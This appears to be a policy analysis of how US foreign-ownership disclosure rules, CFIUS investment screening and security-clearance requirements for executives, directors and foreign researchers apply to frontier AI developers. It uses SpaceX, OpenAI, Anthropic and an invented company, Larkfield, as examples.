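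The testimony is evidence that Chinese money reached a cleared contractor, but not that the investors gained any secrets or influence. Their stakes might have been too small to report under the form's ownership question. A company could fail to report even a larger stake if it did not know who had invested in an offshore fund. The amount of foreign money is a poor guide to the risk in such a case, because DCSA can assess a publicly announced investment by GIC more easily than a much smaller one made through a chain of offshore entities.

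### Data centers, host governments and customers

In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. That November xAI and Humain announced a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia. Neither deal required the foreign partner to own shares in the AI developer, but each would place valuable computers, and possibly model weights, in a country whose government has legal and physical power over the site.

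On the disclosure form, a developer would report such a deal under question 5, which covers contracts and other arrangements with foreign persons. Long-term payments to the operator would also count as obligations under question 6. If the developer owned 10 percent or more of a foreign company that ran the site, question 2 would apply as well.

Microsoft handled a foreign partner differently in its 2024 deal with G42. It invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies said a binding agreement gave the US and Emirati governments assurances about the secure and responsible use of AI. The New York Times reported that the arrangement put protections on the AI products shared with G42 and required G42 to remove Chinese equipment.

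In that deal, the American company invested in the foreign one, so G42 did not gain a stake in Microsoft. Microsoft would still have to report Smith's position on the form, because question 8 covers managers who also serve a foreign company. But the assurances covered what G42 could do with the technology, which the contractor program's standard agreements mostly do not cover. That makes the assurances a closer precedent for protecting weights abroad, although outsiders cannot easily check how well the parties have kept them.

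Foreign customers count as well. The form's threshold is 15 percent of revenue from all foreign sources combined, which a developer that sells worldwide could easily exceed. *The China Clause* (Zhou 2026) notes a related warning in Anthropic's registration filing that future US rules could stop the company from serving customers linked to China, or make it add technical controls on access. Such rules would make the company less dependent on some foreign buyers, but it would lose their business.

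### An invented developer under the test

Suppose a developer called Larkfield is worth $50 billion, earns $4 billion a year and has an agency to sponsor it for a Top Secret facility clearance. It has five kinds of foreign tie:

- A sovereign fund owns 6 percent, worth $3 billion, and has no board seat.
- A foreign technology company owns 12 percent, worth $6 billion, and has appointed one of its own executives to Larkfield's board.
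- Foreign lenders are owed $6 billion. Banks provided $5 billion and may take over Larkfield's operations if it misses payments. The sovereign fund lent the other $1 billion, which it can convert into shares.
- Customers abroad provide 35 percent of revenue, or $1.4 billion. One foreign telephone company pays $240 million of that.
- Larkfield trains its largest model in a foreign data center run by a state-backed company.

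The table applies the form as published by the Department of Defense. The remedies are the likely ones, since DCSA has wide discretion.

| Foreign tie | Questions answered yes | Likely remedy | What the foreign party would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign fund | 1 (ownership); 5 if it has a side agreement | Board resolution | Any access to classified information |
| Technology company | 1; 3 (foreign director); 4 if its rights give it power over appointments or decisions; 5; 8 (a director with a foreign job) | Security control agreement | Its director's access to classified matters, and free contact with Larkfield's staff |
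| Lenders | 6 (debt); 4 because of the takeover right | New loan terms or repayment | The right to take over operations |
| Customers | 5 (contracts); 7 (revenue) | A wider range of buyers, or proof that Larkfield could survive without them | Possibly nothing |
| Data center operator | 5; 6 if Larkfield owes it long-term payments | Separation from classified work | Possibly nothing |

The sovereign fund would lose the least, because under a board resolution it would keep its shares, votes and profits. But its ownership by a foreign government and the convertible loan would both count against Larkfield in the review. If the fund converted the $1 billion at today's share price, its stake would rise from 6 percent to about 7.8 percent.

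The technology company would lose much more if it had invested in order to work closely with Larkfield. Its director could still discuss products and finances, but visits, email and shared services between the two companies would have to follow approved procedures.

The technology company could avoid most of these limits by giving up its board seat and any special rights. DCSA might then accept a board resolution for both shareholders, even though one owns twice as much as the other. But if the technology company kept its seat and had a veto over Larkfield's budget, DCSA might decide that it effectively controlled the business and require a special security agreement. Larkfield would then normally need further government approval to see the Top Secret information it wanted.

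The banks could keep their interest payments but would probably have to give up the takeover right, and might charge more for the loan as a result. Larkfield's foreign customers are a harder problem, because it can't reduce their share of revenue by amending a shareholder agreement. Foreign revenue is more than twice the 15 percent threshold, and the telephone company's 6 percent share is just over the limit for a single source, though neither figure disqualifies Larkfield.

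### What the test misses about model weights

The test in the Code of Federal Regulations concerns classified information and classified contracts, and Larkfield's commercial weights are not classified. The data center operator may physically control the machines that hold them, but if no classified work is done there, DCSA has little reason under the test to object.

The technology company's director could also attend a board discussion of an unreleased model, and a license could give that company a copy of the weights. The security control agreement would keep the director out of classified matters but might not prevent either of these. Larkfield would have to disclose the license, and export controls might restrict it, but protecting a model developed without government secrets would not be the agreement's main purpose.

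A test designed to protect weights would rank Larkfield's foreign ties differently, starting with anyone who could copy the weights, tamper with training or learn the methods behind it. The data center operator would probably come first and the technology company second. Most customers who used the model over the internet would be near the bottom, as would the sovereign fund unless it had special information rights.

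DCSA might be able to apply the existing test slightly more broadly. Suppose Larkfield delivered a copy of its model for use on a classified network. If the foreign data center operator had tampered with training, the copy could perform badly or contain a hidden flaw, which would harm the classified contract. Officials could cite that risk to demand better control over the data center. They could do little about theft on the same grounds, because the government's copy would work just as well after someone else had copied the model.

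### The proposed rule for unclassified contracts

The defense acquisition rule proposed in May 2026 under section 847 (DFARS Case 2021-D011) would use a wider test for companies that have never held a facility clearance. The Federal Register text (2026) defines foreign influence over such companies partly as power that may put "sensitive data, systems, or processes" at risk. The information would not have to be classified.

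This wording might cover model weights if the military depended on the model, but the proposal does not define the terms. The disclosure requirement is also tied to a contract, so a developer that sold nothing to the Defense Department would not have to disclose anything to it, however powerful its models were.

For a contract or subcontract above the $5 million threshold, a company would file the same Standard Form 328, name its beneficial owners (the people or entities with real power over its shares), and certify that the information was current, accurate and complete. Contracting officers could not award, modify, or exercise an option to extend a covered contract unless DCSA's industrial security database listed the company as eligible.

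A company with too much foreign influence could still win the contract if it agreed, when signing, to put limits in place within 90 days. The office buying the product or service would decide whether a risk existed, with advice from DCSA. If a change in ownership later seemed to put the company under foreign influence, it would have three business days to report the details. If DCSA notified the company of a risk, the company would have ten business days to begin a plan.

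The exemption for commercial products and services would matter most to AI developers. A Pentagon office that bought ordinary access to a commercial model would not normally trigger the rule, even if it paid more than $5 million. A senior official could remove the exemption on security grounds, but the department had not yet chosen that official when it published the proposal.

It did explain that it wanted the power to include commercial purchases because the risk comes from who owns the company, not necessarily from what the company sells. That reasoning fits AI developers well, since a standard model could be important to military planning even if the developer also sold it to banks and schools.

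The July 2025 Pentagon agreements, worth up to $200 million each, were far above the dollar threshold. But they were for prototypes, which the department often buys through flexible contracts called "other transaction agreements". According to Squire Patton Boggs, early commenters objected that a mandatory eligibility check does not suit these agreements, which depend on quick deals with companies new to defense work. It is therefore uncertain how many frontier AI deals the rule would reach.

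### Industry's objections

CODSIA (2026), a council of eight industry associations that includes defense manufacturers and software companies, accepted that the department should know who owns its suppliers. But it argued that the proposal went far beyond disclosure, because a slow review could stop a contract or extension even when officials had found no serious risk. It wanted work to continue in such cases if the company had filed everything on time.

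The council also asked the department to specify whether the senior official would remove the commercial exemption one contract at a time or for a whole category of products. The answer could determine how much of an AI developer's business the rule covered. Removing the exemption for one model used to plan operations would affect few sales, while removing it for all large language models could affect nearly every large Pentagon purchase from AI developers.

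CODSIA pointed out that a public company cannot reasonably track every investor's nationality, because thousands of people may own its shares and the list changes every day. It asked the department to state that scattered, passive foreign shareholders do not by themselves create a risk that no agreement could fix. This request is reasonable and would help a listed developer such as Anthropic, but it would not address an investor who used several small funds to hide a larger stake.

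The deadlines drew some of the strongest criticism. Early commenters said DCSA's existing reviews often take 40 weeks or more, about three times as long as the proposed 90 days for putting limits in place. CODSIA added that a company might need consent from its investors and lenders before changing their rights. Larkfield, for example, could not remove its banks' takeover right on its own, although the proposal would require it only to begin a plan within ten business days.

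A fixed deadline has some value, because a foreign owner could otherwise delay an agreement while the company kept working. CODSIA proposed instead that DCSA set the schedule according to the risk and the complexity of the ownership, with temporary measures in the meantime. That would suit a complicated investment better, provided the temporary measures actually restricted the investor.

The proposal also does not specify which measures would be adequate for a company without a clearance, as Squire Patton Boggs noted. The standard agreements rely on cleared outside directors and on keeping foreign owners away from classified information, so DCSA could not reuse them unchanged at a company that has no such directors or information. Officials could write new terms to protect weights or training systems, but an investor deciding whether to buy 12 percent of a developer would not know those terms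 in advance.

The department estimated that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, 57 percent of them small businesses. It multiplied the 3,774 companies that win such contracts in an average year by two bidders per contract and five subcontractors per bidder. The estimate is rough and leaves out purely commercial contracts because the department could not predict how many would lose the exemption. CODSIA wanted a pilot first, citing GAO's findings that the database was slow and often unavailable.

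The proposed rule received 36 public comments before the comment period closed on July 6, 2026. It was still a proposal on July 21, when Butzel's *Analyzing DoD’s Proposal to Require Extensive FOCI Disclosures and Mitigation Measures* (2026) appeared. In *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026), Covington had expected a final version later in the year.

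## What investment screening already requires of AI companies

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can already review a foreign stake in an AI developer that has never held a government contract or had access to classified documents. The proposed defense rule, by contrast, would apply only to companies that sell to the Pentagon.

The Treasury Department chairs CFIUS, a committee of federal agencies that also includes the departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy and Justice. The committee can clear an investment, attach conditions to it, or refer it to the president, who can prohibit the deal or order the investor to sell. These powers come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, and the CFIUS annual report to Congress for 2025 describes how the committee has used them.

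### Which stakes CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any transaction that would give a foreign person control of a US business, whatever the business does. Control means the power to decide important matters, even if the investor never uses it. The definition, in eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, lists such matters, including selling the main assets and approving the operating budget. It also lists the company's policies on nonpublic technical information and the hiring and firing of employees with access to sensitive technology, both of which would matter a great deal at an AI developer.

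An investor's rights matter more than the size of its stake. In the regulation's examples, an investor with 7 percent of the votes has control because it can also terminate significant contracts. An investor with 13 percent and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders, such as a veto over selling the whole company. Five unrelated foreign investors who own half of a company between them have control if they have agreed, even informally, to act together.

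CFIUS can also review stakes that fall short of control, but only in businesses that deal with critical technology, certain critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Under section 800.211 of its regulations, a stake of any size qualifies if it gives the foreign investor one of these rights:

- a board seat, an observer's place on the board, or the right to nominate someone to either
- access to nonpublic technical information about the infrastructure, or of the kind needed to make the critical technology
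- a part in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares.

In an example reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, the right to nominate one director is enough to make an investment subject to review, because the company's subsidiary makes a critical technology. Qualifying investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from review of noncontrolling investments, but not of deals that give them control.

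A foreign investor can hold 10 percent or less of the votes without review if it does so solely as a passive investment. It can hold more if the stake brings neither control nor any of the listed rights. eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* also lets a foreign investor sit on a fund's advisory board without review if, among other conditions, the fund is managed exclusively by a general partner that is not foreign, and the investor has no say over the fund's investments and no access to the technical information.

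### When an AI developer falls inside

A frontier developer probably counts as a sensitive business because of its users' data. FindLaw gives the regulation's example of a credit reporting agency with consumer reports on more than a million people. Holding identifiable health information about that many people also qualifies a business, and users tell chatbots a lot about their health.

It is less clear that a frontier model counts as critical technology. The regulations define the term by reference to export controls, so a model's status depends on the government's control lists. The export control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models in the summer of 2026 barred foreign nationals from using two named models, according to Fortune (2026). Such an order does not necessarily add the models to a control list, so even those two may not have qualified.

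This uncertainty affects how well CFIUS can protect model weights. If a model is not a critical technology, its weights and training methods would not seem to count as protected technical information. A foreign investor with no board seat and no control of the company could then negotiate access to them without giving CFIUS grounds to review the investment.

Most filings are voluntary, but section 800.401 of the regulations requires one at least 30 days before the deal closes in two situations. The first is when a foreign investor acquires 25 percent or more of the votes in a sensitive business and a foreign government owns at least 49 percent of that investor. The state funds that have bought into Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI probably hold far less than 25 percent. The second is when the business makes a critical technology that it would need a license to export to the investor. If Commerce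 put frontier weights on a control list, a foreign technology partner that wanted a board seat might have to file, however small its stake.

### Review stages and deadlines

The parties can file a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice begins a review of up to 45 days, and CFIUS can add an investigation of up to 45 more. A deal that would give a foreign government control goes to an investigation unless officials find that it would not harm national security. If CFIUS refers a deal to the president, the president has 15 days to decide, so a contested case could take 105 days after CFIUS accepts the notice.

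Some cases take much longer. Parties who need more time to negotiate conditions can withdraw their notice and file again, which restarts the review period. Parties withdrew 61 of the notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51. Gaps in government funding that year also paused the review periods of active cases for more than 120 days in total.

Reed Smith's *CFIUS annual report for 2025* (2026) lists 347 covered transactions in 2025, 207 notices and 140 declarations. CFIUS cleared 67 percent of them in the first stage, not counting days lost to funding gaps. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) quotes a Treasury statement that CFIUS had approved more than 90 percent of the transactions it reviewed over five years.

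Investors file voluntarily because clearance gives them a "safe harbor", meaning CFIUS will not normally review the same deal again. Its power to review an uncleared deal never expires, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). Officials look for unreported deals in tips, press reports, commercial databases and classified intelligence. In 2025 they identified thousands of candidates, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine.

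### What a national security agreement contains

When CFIUS finds a risk that conditions could reduce, it usually negotiates a national security agreement with the parties. It cleared 15 of the notices filed in 2025 on such terms, about 7 percent. Some of the tools are familiar from the contractor program, including proxy agreements, voting trusts and security committees. Agreements made in 2025 also included terms that:

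- limited the sharing of intellectual property and technical information
- allowed only authorized people to use certain technology, systems or facilities
- required a security officer, director or board observer approved by the government
- separated computer networks, or kept certain facilities and operations in the United States
- required the government's consent before the company changed where it stored data
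- required independent audits, or advance notice to a third-party monitor of visits by foreign nationals
- required the government's approval before the investor increased its stake or gained new rights.

None of these terms depends on the information being classified. CFIUS could therefore bar a foreign investor from accessing a developer's commercial weights, which the contractor program's standard agreements would not be designed to do. But CFIUS's conditions can address only risks that arise from the transaction, so it could not use a 12 percent foreign stake to require the developer to defend against foreign hackers in general.

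At the end of 2025, the member agencies were monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. The agencies require regular reports from the companies, and their officials may inspect records and test access controls. They made 40 site visits that year, roughly one for every six agreements, down from 79 in 2024 according to the law firm Pillsbury. Third-party monitors and auditors also do some of the checking, so the fall in visits only partly reflects the change in oversight.

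For agreements made since late December 2024, the maximum penalty for a violation is $5 million, the value of the transaction or the value of the violator's interest in the business, whichever is greatest. For an investor with a $6 billion stake in a developer, the maximum would be at least $6 billion. Actual penalties have been far smaller. The largest Treasury has publicized, in 2024, was $60 million against T-Mobile for failing to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and being slow to report some incidents. CFIUS can also reopen its review after a material breach.

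The 2025 report discloses no civil penalties, though Pillsbury cautions that there may have been some. CFIUS formally determined in two cases that parties had broken the mandatory filing rules.

### Rain AI and the frontier developers

The best-known AI case concerned Rain AI, a small startup that designed AI chips inspired by the brain and had early backing from OpenAI's Sam Altman. Prosperity7, a venture capital fund controlled by the Saudi oil company Aramco, was a lead investor in the startup's $25 million funding round in 2022. CFIUS later told the fund to unwind the investment, and it sold its shares to a Silicon Valley firm called Grep VC, according to Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023). Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

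CFIUS did not explain its decision, but Bloomberg reported the case in the context of Washington's growing concern about Gulf funds with close ties to China. CFIUS ruled against the fund even though Rain's technology was still at an early stage, the whole round was tiny by the standards of frontier AI, and the fund already owned the shares. In both cases from the 2025 filings that reached a presidential decision, the deal had already closed and the order required the investor to sell, according to Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026).

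Public sources do not appear to show whether CFIUS has reviewed any foreign stake in Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. The law requires CFIUS to keep even the existence of a filing confidential, with few exceptions, so a review could have taken place without being reported. Alternatively, the developers may have avoided reviews by giving foreign funds shares and little else.

Some companies have gone further than the screening rules require. Chinese investors were being shut out of the stock market listings of some American AI companies, including SpaceX, according to The Business Times' *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms, including SpaceX* (2026). CFIUS could not normally review a Chinese fund's purchase of a small number of listed shares with no special rights.

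### The America First policy and the fast track

President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy in February 2025, asking for closer scrutiny of Chinese investment and an easier path for investors from allied and partner countries. According to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), the easier path was for investors that avoid partnering with US adversaries. The administration also wanted fewer long-running mitigation agreements. Dechert noted that clearances with conditions were already declining before this administration, so the policy cannot explain the whole decline.

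A preference for time-limited conditions would be poorly suited to AI developers. Selling a sensitive unit can permanently remove a risk, but an investor with a board seat could learn something new about each generation of models, so CFIUS would need to keep monitoring the investment for as long as the investor held the seat.

Treasury announced the fast track, now called the Known Investor Program, in May 2025 and began a pilot that year. An investor gives CFIUS detailed information about its structure and dealings before it has a deal to file, so officials can start their checks early. The proposed criteria concern the investor's history with CFIUS and its ties to adversary countries and sanctioned parties, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). They are not formally limited to particular countries. The law firm Wiley Rein, in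 *CFIUS Seeks Comment On Known Investor Program* (2026), described a requirement for three filings in the past three years, with another expected within twelve months.

The program was still a pilot in September 2026, when a Treasury official expected a full launch in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). Pillsbury expected the program to benefit mainly frequent filers from countries that CFIUS considers low-risk, and warned that the application requires far more information than an ordinary filing.

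Some investors in frontier AI might qualify. From 2023 to 2025, CFIUS handled 61 notices involving acquirers from the United Arab Emirates, 60 from Japan and 43 from Singapore. But knowing an investor well does not determine what a developer should let it see. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that investment between allies can still give adversaries indirect access. CFIUS once flagged a German drug company's plan to buy another German firm with US operations because the buyer was a subsidiary of a Chinese investment firm.

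### How the two systems treat the same company

CFIUS reviews a transaction, while the contractor program reviews the company itself for as long as it holds a clearance. The two can reach very different results, as the table shows for Larkfield, the invented developer from the previous section. The table assumes that Larkfield holds enough personal data to count as a sensitive business.

| Foreign tie | CFIUS | Contractor program |
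|---|---|---|
| Sovereign fund with 6 percent and no board seat | Outside review if the stake is passive | Disclosure, and probably a board resolution |
| Technology company with 12 percent and a director | Can review the deal and set conditions | Probably a security control agreement |
| Banks that may take over operations after a missed payment | Normally outside review until a default is near | New loan terms or repayment |
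| Customers who provide 35 percent of revenue | Outside review | Disclosure, and perhaps a wider range of buyers |
| Foreign company that runs a data center | Outside review unless it also acquires an interest in Larkfield | Disclosure, and separation from classified work |

CFIUS sees fewer of Larkfield's foreign ties but could do more about the technology company, since it could keep that company's director away from the weights. If the technology company could also veto Larkfield's budget, CFIUS could treat it as controlling Larkfield, and it would no longer matter whether Larkfield was a sensitive business.

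CFIUS has more trouble with changes after it clears a deal. Suppose it had cleared the technology company's investment without conditions five years earlier, when Larkfield made office software. The safe harbor would normally prevent a second review, even though Larkfield now trains frontier models. Officials could act if the investor bought a larger stake with new rights, or if the parties had misstated something important. In the contractor program, Larkfield would have to report material changes in its foreign ties, and DCSA could reconsider the limits on the investor when the risk changed. But that protection would end if Larkfield gave up its clearance.

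If Larkfield had no foreign investors and no classified contract, neither CFIUS nor DCSA would require it to guard against foreign intelligence services, which could still recruit one of its engineers or break into its servers.

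## Clearance rules for directors and executives

The contractor program vets both a company's foreign owners and the Americans who run it. DCSA can refuse a clearance to a company with no foreign money if it does not trust the chief executive.

### Who goes on the list

The senior management official, the facility security officer and the insider threat official must always be cleared. The senior management official is the hardest of the three to replace with a figurehead because, under eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, that person must make decisions based on classified reports about threats.

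The company must also list any other official who holds a majority interest in it, or who has "direct or indirect authority to influence or decide" matters affecting its management, its operations or its classified contracts. This wording is broad enough to cover someone who never gives an order but chooses the people who do. DCSA must agree to the list, and it decides whether each of these other officials needs a clearance or the company may instead exclude them from classified information.

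### What an exclusion resolution certifies

To exclude someone, the company's board passes a formal resolution and sends DCSA a copy. The board certifies that the named person does not need classified information, will not have it and can be effectively kept away from it. It also certifies that the person "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely affect" the company's policies or practices in classified work. If the person has a lower clearance than the company's, the board certifies the same things about Secret or Top Secret information only.

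The Department of Defense defines access as the "ability and opportunity" to learn classified information, so a director or executive's promise not to look isn't enough to exclude them. The company also has to control which meetings they can join and which systems they can open.

The statement about power is harder to make truthfully. Someone who can fire the facility security officer can affect classified work far more than a retired scientist with one of eleven board seats, who can do little alone. The rule does not define "adversely affect". The phrase could cover only weakening security or disrupting a contract, or it could extend to a director who wants the company to refuse certain military uses of its product. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that some officials would prefer the broader reading.

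A board can also exclude a parent company by name, and the parent then needs no clearance of its own. This is easiest to justify for a holding company that collects dividends and takes no part in the subsidiary's classified work.

Temporary exclusions cover changes in senior leadership. If a cleared company appoints a new chief executive, the board can exclude that person while the government completes its vetting, which may take many months. Meanwhile, a cleared employee must be able to carry out the new executive's security duties. The company cannot temporarily exclude its facility security officer or insider threat official, because a cleared employee must always fill those posts. eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* sets out these terms. The temporary resolution sensibly leaves out the statement about power, since nobody could truthfully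 certify that a new chief executive had no influence over the company.

### When the government refuses a chief executive

A temporary exclusion cannot solve the problem if the clearance is ultimately denied. A chief executive who was also the senior management official would then have to give up that post.

The company could give the post to another executive, but the chief executive would still belong on the list of key managers. The board would then need to certify that the chief executive could not harm the company's classified work. DCSA might accept this if a subsidiary with its own president and security staff did all the classified work and the parent stayed out of it. The claim would be very hard to defend at a single company where everyone reports to the chief executive.

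If no arrangement satisfied DCSA, the agency could invalidate or revoke the company's clearance. The company would have to replace its chief executive or give up its classified business.

### SpaceX and Elon Musk

The best-documented test of these rules involves SpaceX, which owns xAI. The evidence mostly predates SpaceX's purchase of xAI and comes largely from *Elon Musk and SpaceX face federal reviews after violations of security reporting*, a December 2024 New York Times article based on internal documents and mostly anonymous sources.

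Marcus's *Judge forces Trump administration to tell what security clearance Musk had* reports that Musk held a Secret clearance until about 2018, when SpaceX applied for a Top Secret one. DCSA took more than two years to approve it, over twice the average. Concerns included Musk smoking marijuana on a podcast during that time and Tesla's factory in China. The article also reports that in February 2025 Musk wrote of having a Top Secret clearance "for many years" and other clearances that are themselves classified.

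A Top Secret clearance does not give access to every program. Around August 2023 the Air Force denied Musk access to its special access programs, which have tighter controls. A Pentagon official attributed the refusal to possible security risks, including Musk's foreign investments and his extensive contacts with foreign officials, some of which he had failed to explain. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, declined to discuss Musk but cautioned that a refusal does not necessarily mean officials consider someone a risk, because access depends on a strict need to know.

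The Wall Street Journal found that SpaceX had also held back from requesting a higher clearance for Musk. According to Fox Business' *Why Elon Musk doesn't have access to all of SpaceX's top secret*, the company's lawyers advised against it because officials would have asked about foreign contacts and past drug use, and the answers could have endangered his existing clearance. The two accounts are compatible if they concern different kinds of access.

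A chief executive can therefore satisfy the rule on key managers and still be ineligible for some of the company's most sensitive work. The standard exclusion resolution does not fit this situation well, because it covers all classified information or a whole level of it rather than individual programs. SpaceX executives assured the Defense Department that they kept Musk out of the most sensitive discussions, but officials still worried that he had joined some of them.

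The evidence about reporting is more troubling. Cleared people must tell the government about foreign travel, foreign contacts, drug use and other matters. The New York Times reported that from at least 2021, Musk and SpaceX left out some details of trips and of meetings with foreign leaders. The Air Force pays SpaceX to employ staff who make sure these reports are filed, but those employees let Musk ignore many of the procedures because they feared for their jobs. Senior managers sometimes told them not to report things that Musk had already posted online.

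In November 2024, Cody Miller, an Army veteran who worked on clearances at SpaceX, emailed senior executives and accused them of choosing which government rules to follow. The human resources department pressed Miller to leave the same day, and Miller resigned.

Later that month senators wrote to the Pentagon's inspector general and the attorney general about a Wall Street Journal report that Musk had spoken several times with Russian President Vladimir Putin since 2022. The U.S. Senate (2024) letter also mentions sustained contact with other senior Russian officials. The inspector general, the Air Force and the Pentagon's intelligence office each reportedly opened a review of SpaceX's reporting. In April 2025 House Oversight Democrats (2025) listed these reviews as compromised investigations in a document about Musk's conflicts of interest.

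When The New York Times published its article, no federal agency had accused Musk of disclosing classified material, and it was unclear whether he had told SpaceX to withhold anything. The newspaper sued DCSA for a list of Musk's clearances. Judge Denise Cote ordered its release in October 2025, finding a public interest in whether SpaceX's leader "holds the appropriate security clearances" (Justice Department, *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Def. Counterintelligence & Sec. Agency*, 2025). In March 2026 she let the government black out two entries on national security grounds, so outsiders still cannot compare Musk's full access with SpaceX's work (Justice Department, *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Defense Counterintelligence & Security Agency*, 2026).

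Musk's formal power has made the problem harder to fix from inside. When SpaceX prepared to list its shares in June 2026, he was to be chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman, with more than 82 percent of the votes, according to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, says these votes let him elect the whole board. If DCSA ever wanted Musk excluded, a board he had chosen would have to certify that he could not harm the classified work.

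The threat of revocation is also weaker than usual for SpaceX. In 2025 the company flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy launches in the main national security launch program, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). The government could hardly suspend the company's classified work without grounding many of its own satellites. A frontier developer whose models the military relied on might gain similar protection.

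### Applying the rules to AI developers

AI developers have some owners and overseers that the program's designers probably did not have in mind. The table shows how DCSA might treat them, based on the rule's wording and the powers described earlier. DCSA could decide differently, and its decisions about them are mostly not public.

| Person or body | Power over the company | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
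| Chief executive of any developer | Runs the business | Clearance, normally as senior management official |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company | Listed; exclusion hard to justify |
| Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Choose four of the seven directors | Probably listed; exclusion open to dispute |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | Their jointly owned company can decide the other three seats | Clearance for those who run the business; exclusion possible for others |
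| A single independent director | One vote on the board | Exclusion credible |
| Elon Musk at SpaceX | Holds the top posts and most of the votes | Clearance |

OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, in its 2025 restructuring, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted. The nonprofit Foundation has the right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, which gives it much the same power as an ordinary corporate parent. To exclude the Foundation, OpenAI Group's board would have to certify that the Foundation, which appointed it, could not adversely affect the company's classified work. Clearing the Foundation would be more convincing, but would extend government vetting to a nonprofit's board.

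It is less clear whether Anthropic's trustees would need clearances. They don't manage the company, and most of them would have no reason to see a classified contract. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's similar rule for companies that hold nuclear secrets, *§ 95.18 Key personnel*, includes trustees among the people whom a board may exclude, according to the text on FindLaw. But Anthropic's trustees, unlike most, can choose a majority of the company's directors, so they could appoint a board that replaced the chief executive or gave up military work.

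Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance in March 2026, when the Trust already existed, so DCSA evidently found an acceptable way to handle the Trust. It may have cleared the trustees, accepted their exclusion or decided that they did not belong on the list.

The co-founders are easier to assess individually. A co-founder who runs research or sits on the board has obvious influence, but exclusion might be reasonable for one who had left the company and kept only a share of the joint vote. Excluding Mark Zuckerberg, who is both chief executive and controlling shareholder of Meta, would be about as hard to justify as excluding Musk.

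If a compulsory regime required clearances for all these people, the government would gain influence over who could supervise an AI company. DCSA could not formally choose a trustee or director, but by refusing a clearance it could exclude a critic of government policy from the most important discussions. The company would also have a reason to appoint someone easier to clear.

### Directors who cannot see the evidence

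At present, uncleared directors can discuss most of what matters for safety, because a developer's main commercial models are not classified. Problems arise when the reason for a decision is secret. In June 2026, two White House offices cited security concerns when they asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners before a wider release, according to a single source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

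If a request to delay a model rested on intelligence about how a foreign service planned to use it, cleared executives could read the intelligence, but an excluded director would have to vote on the delay without knowing whether the threat was serious. That director might also never learn that the model had behaved dangerously on a classified network, even if the public version had the same fault.

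This would be awkward on any board, but it would be especially damaging at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's Trust are supposed to be able to overrule executives who put profit ahead of safety, and they can't do that well if the executives have evidence they are not allowed to share. Arnold's proposal to make the most dangerous models and the methods behind them state secrets would extend this problem from occasional decisions to much of a company's research.

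Defenders of the program can reply that defense companies already deal with this. Foreign-owned contractors, for instance, have a permanent security committee of cleared directors and officers. An AI developer could set up a similar committee of two or three independent directors, who would see the secret evidence and give the full board an unclassified recommendation. One or two cleared trustees could do the same for the Trust. The executives would then not be the only people in the company who knew the facts.

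This works well for a classified contract, which a committee can supervise separately from the rest of the business. It works less well for the release of a flagship model, because the other directors would have to accept a recommendation without being able to check the reasons for it, even though it could cost the company billions of dollars. The need-to-know rule would also still apply, so an agency could brief the chief executive but not the committee.

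The committee would also need protection from the people it supervised. SpaceX employees responsible for enforcing the reporting rules gave way because they could lose their jobs. A foreign owner usually has to notify the government before it removes an outside director from a contractor's board, but section 117.7 gives no such protection to cleared directors at an American-owned company. A regime for AI developers could add it, but that would give the government a say in another board appointment.

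## Researchers who are not US citizens

Normally, only US citizens can hold a personnel clearance, and American AI developers recruit many of their best researchers from abroad. A company that does a little classified work can keep its foreign researchers on the commercial side. That would not work if the government required clearances for everyone who builds the most capable models.

### The exception for rare skills

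The NISPOM rule requires contractors to make every effort to keep foreign citizens out of jobs that may require access to classified information. Section 117.10(k) (eCFR) allows one exception, the *limited access authorization*. The person must have unique or unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently needs, no US citizen who has or could get a clearance can be readily available, and a senior official at the contracting agency must approve.

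The authorization never covers Top Secret information, intelligence, nuclear data or communications security material. It also excludes secrets supplied by another government and anything the United States has not approved for release to the person's own country. It covers NATO information only for citizens of NATO countries who work on a specific NATO contract and whose governments certify their clearance.

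Suppose a Canadian researcher were the only person who could quickly repair a model that an Army office used on Secret supply records. DCSA might authorize access to those records if the government could release them to Canada. DCSA could not authorize access if the customer were an intelligence agency and the files were intelligence reports.

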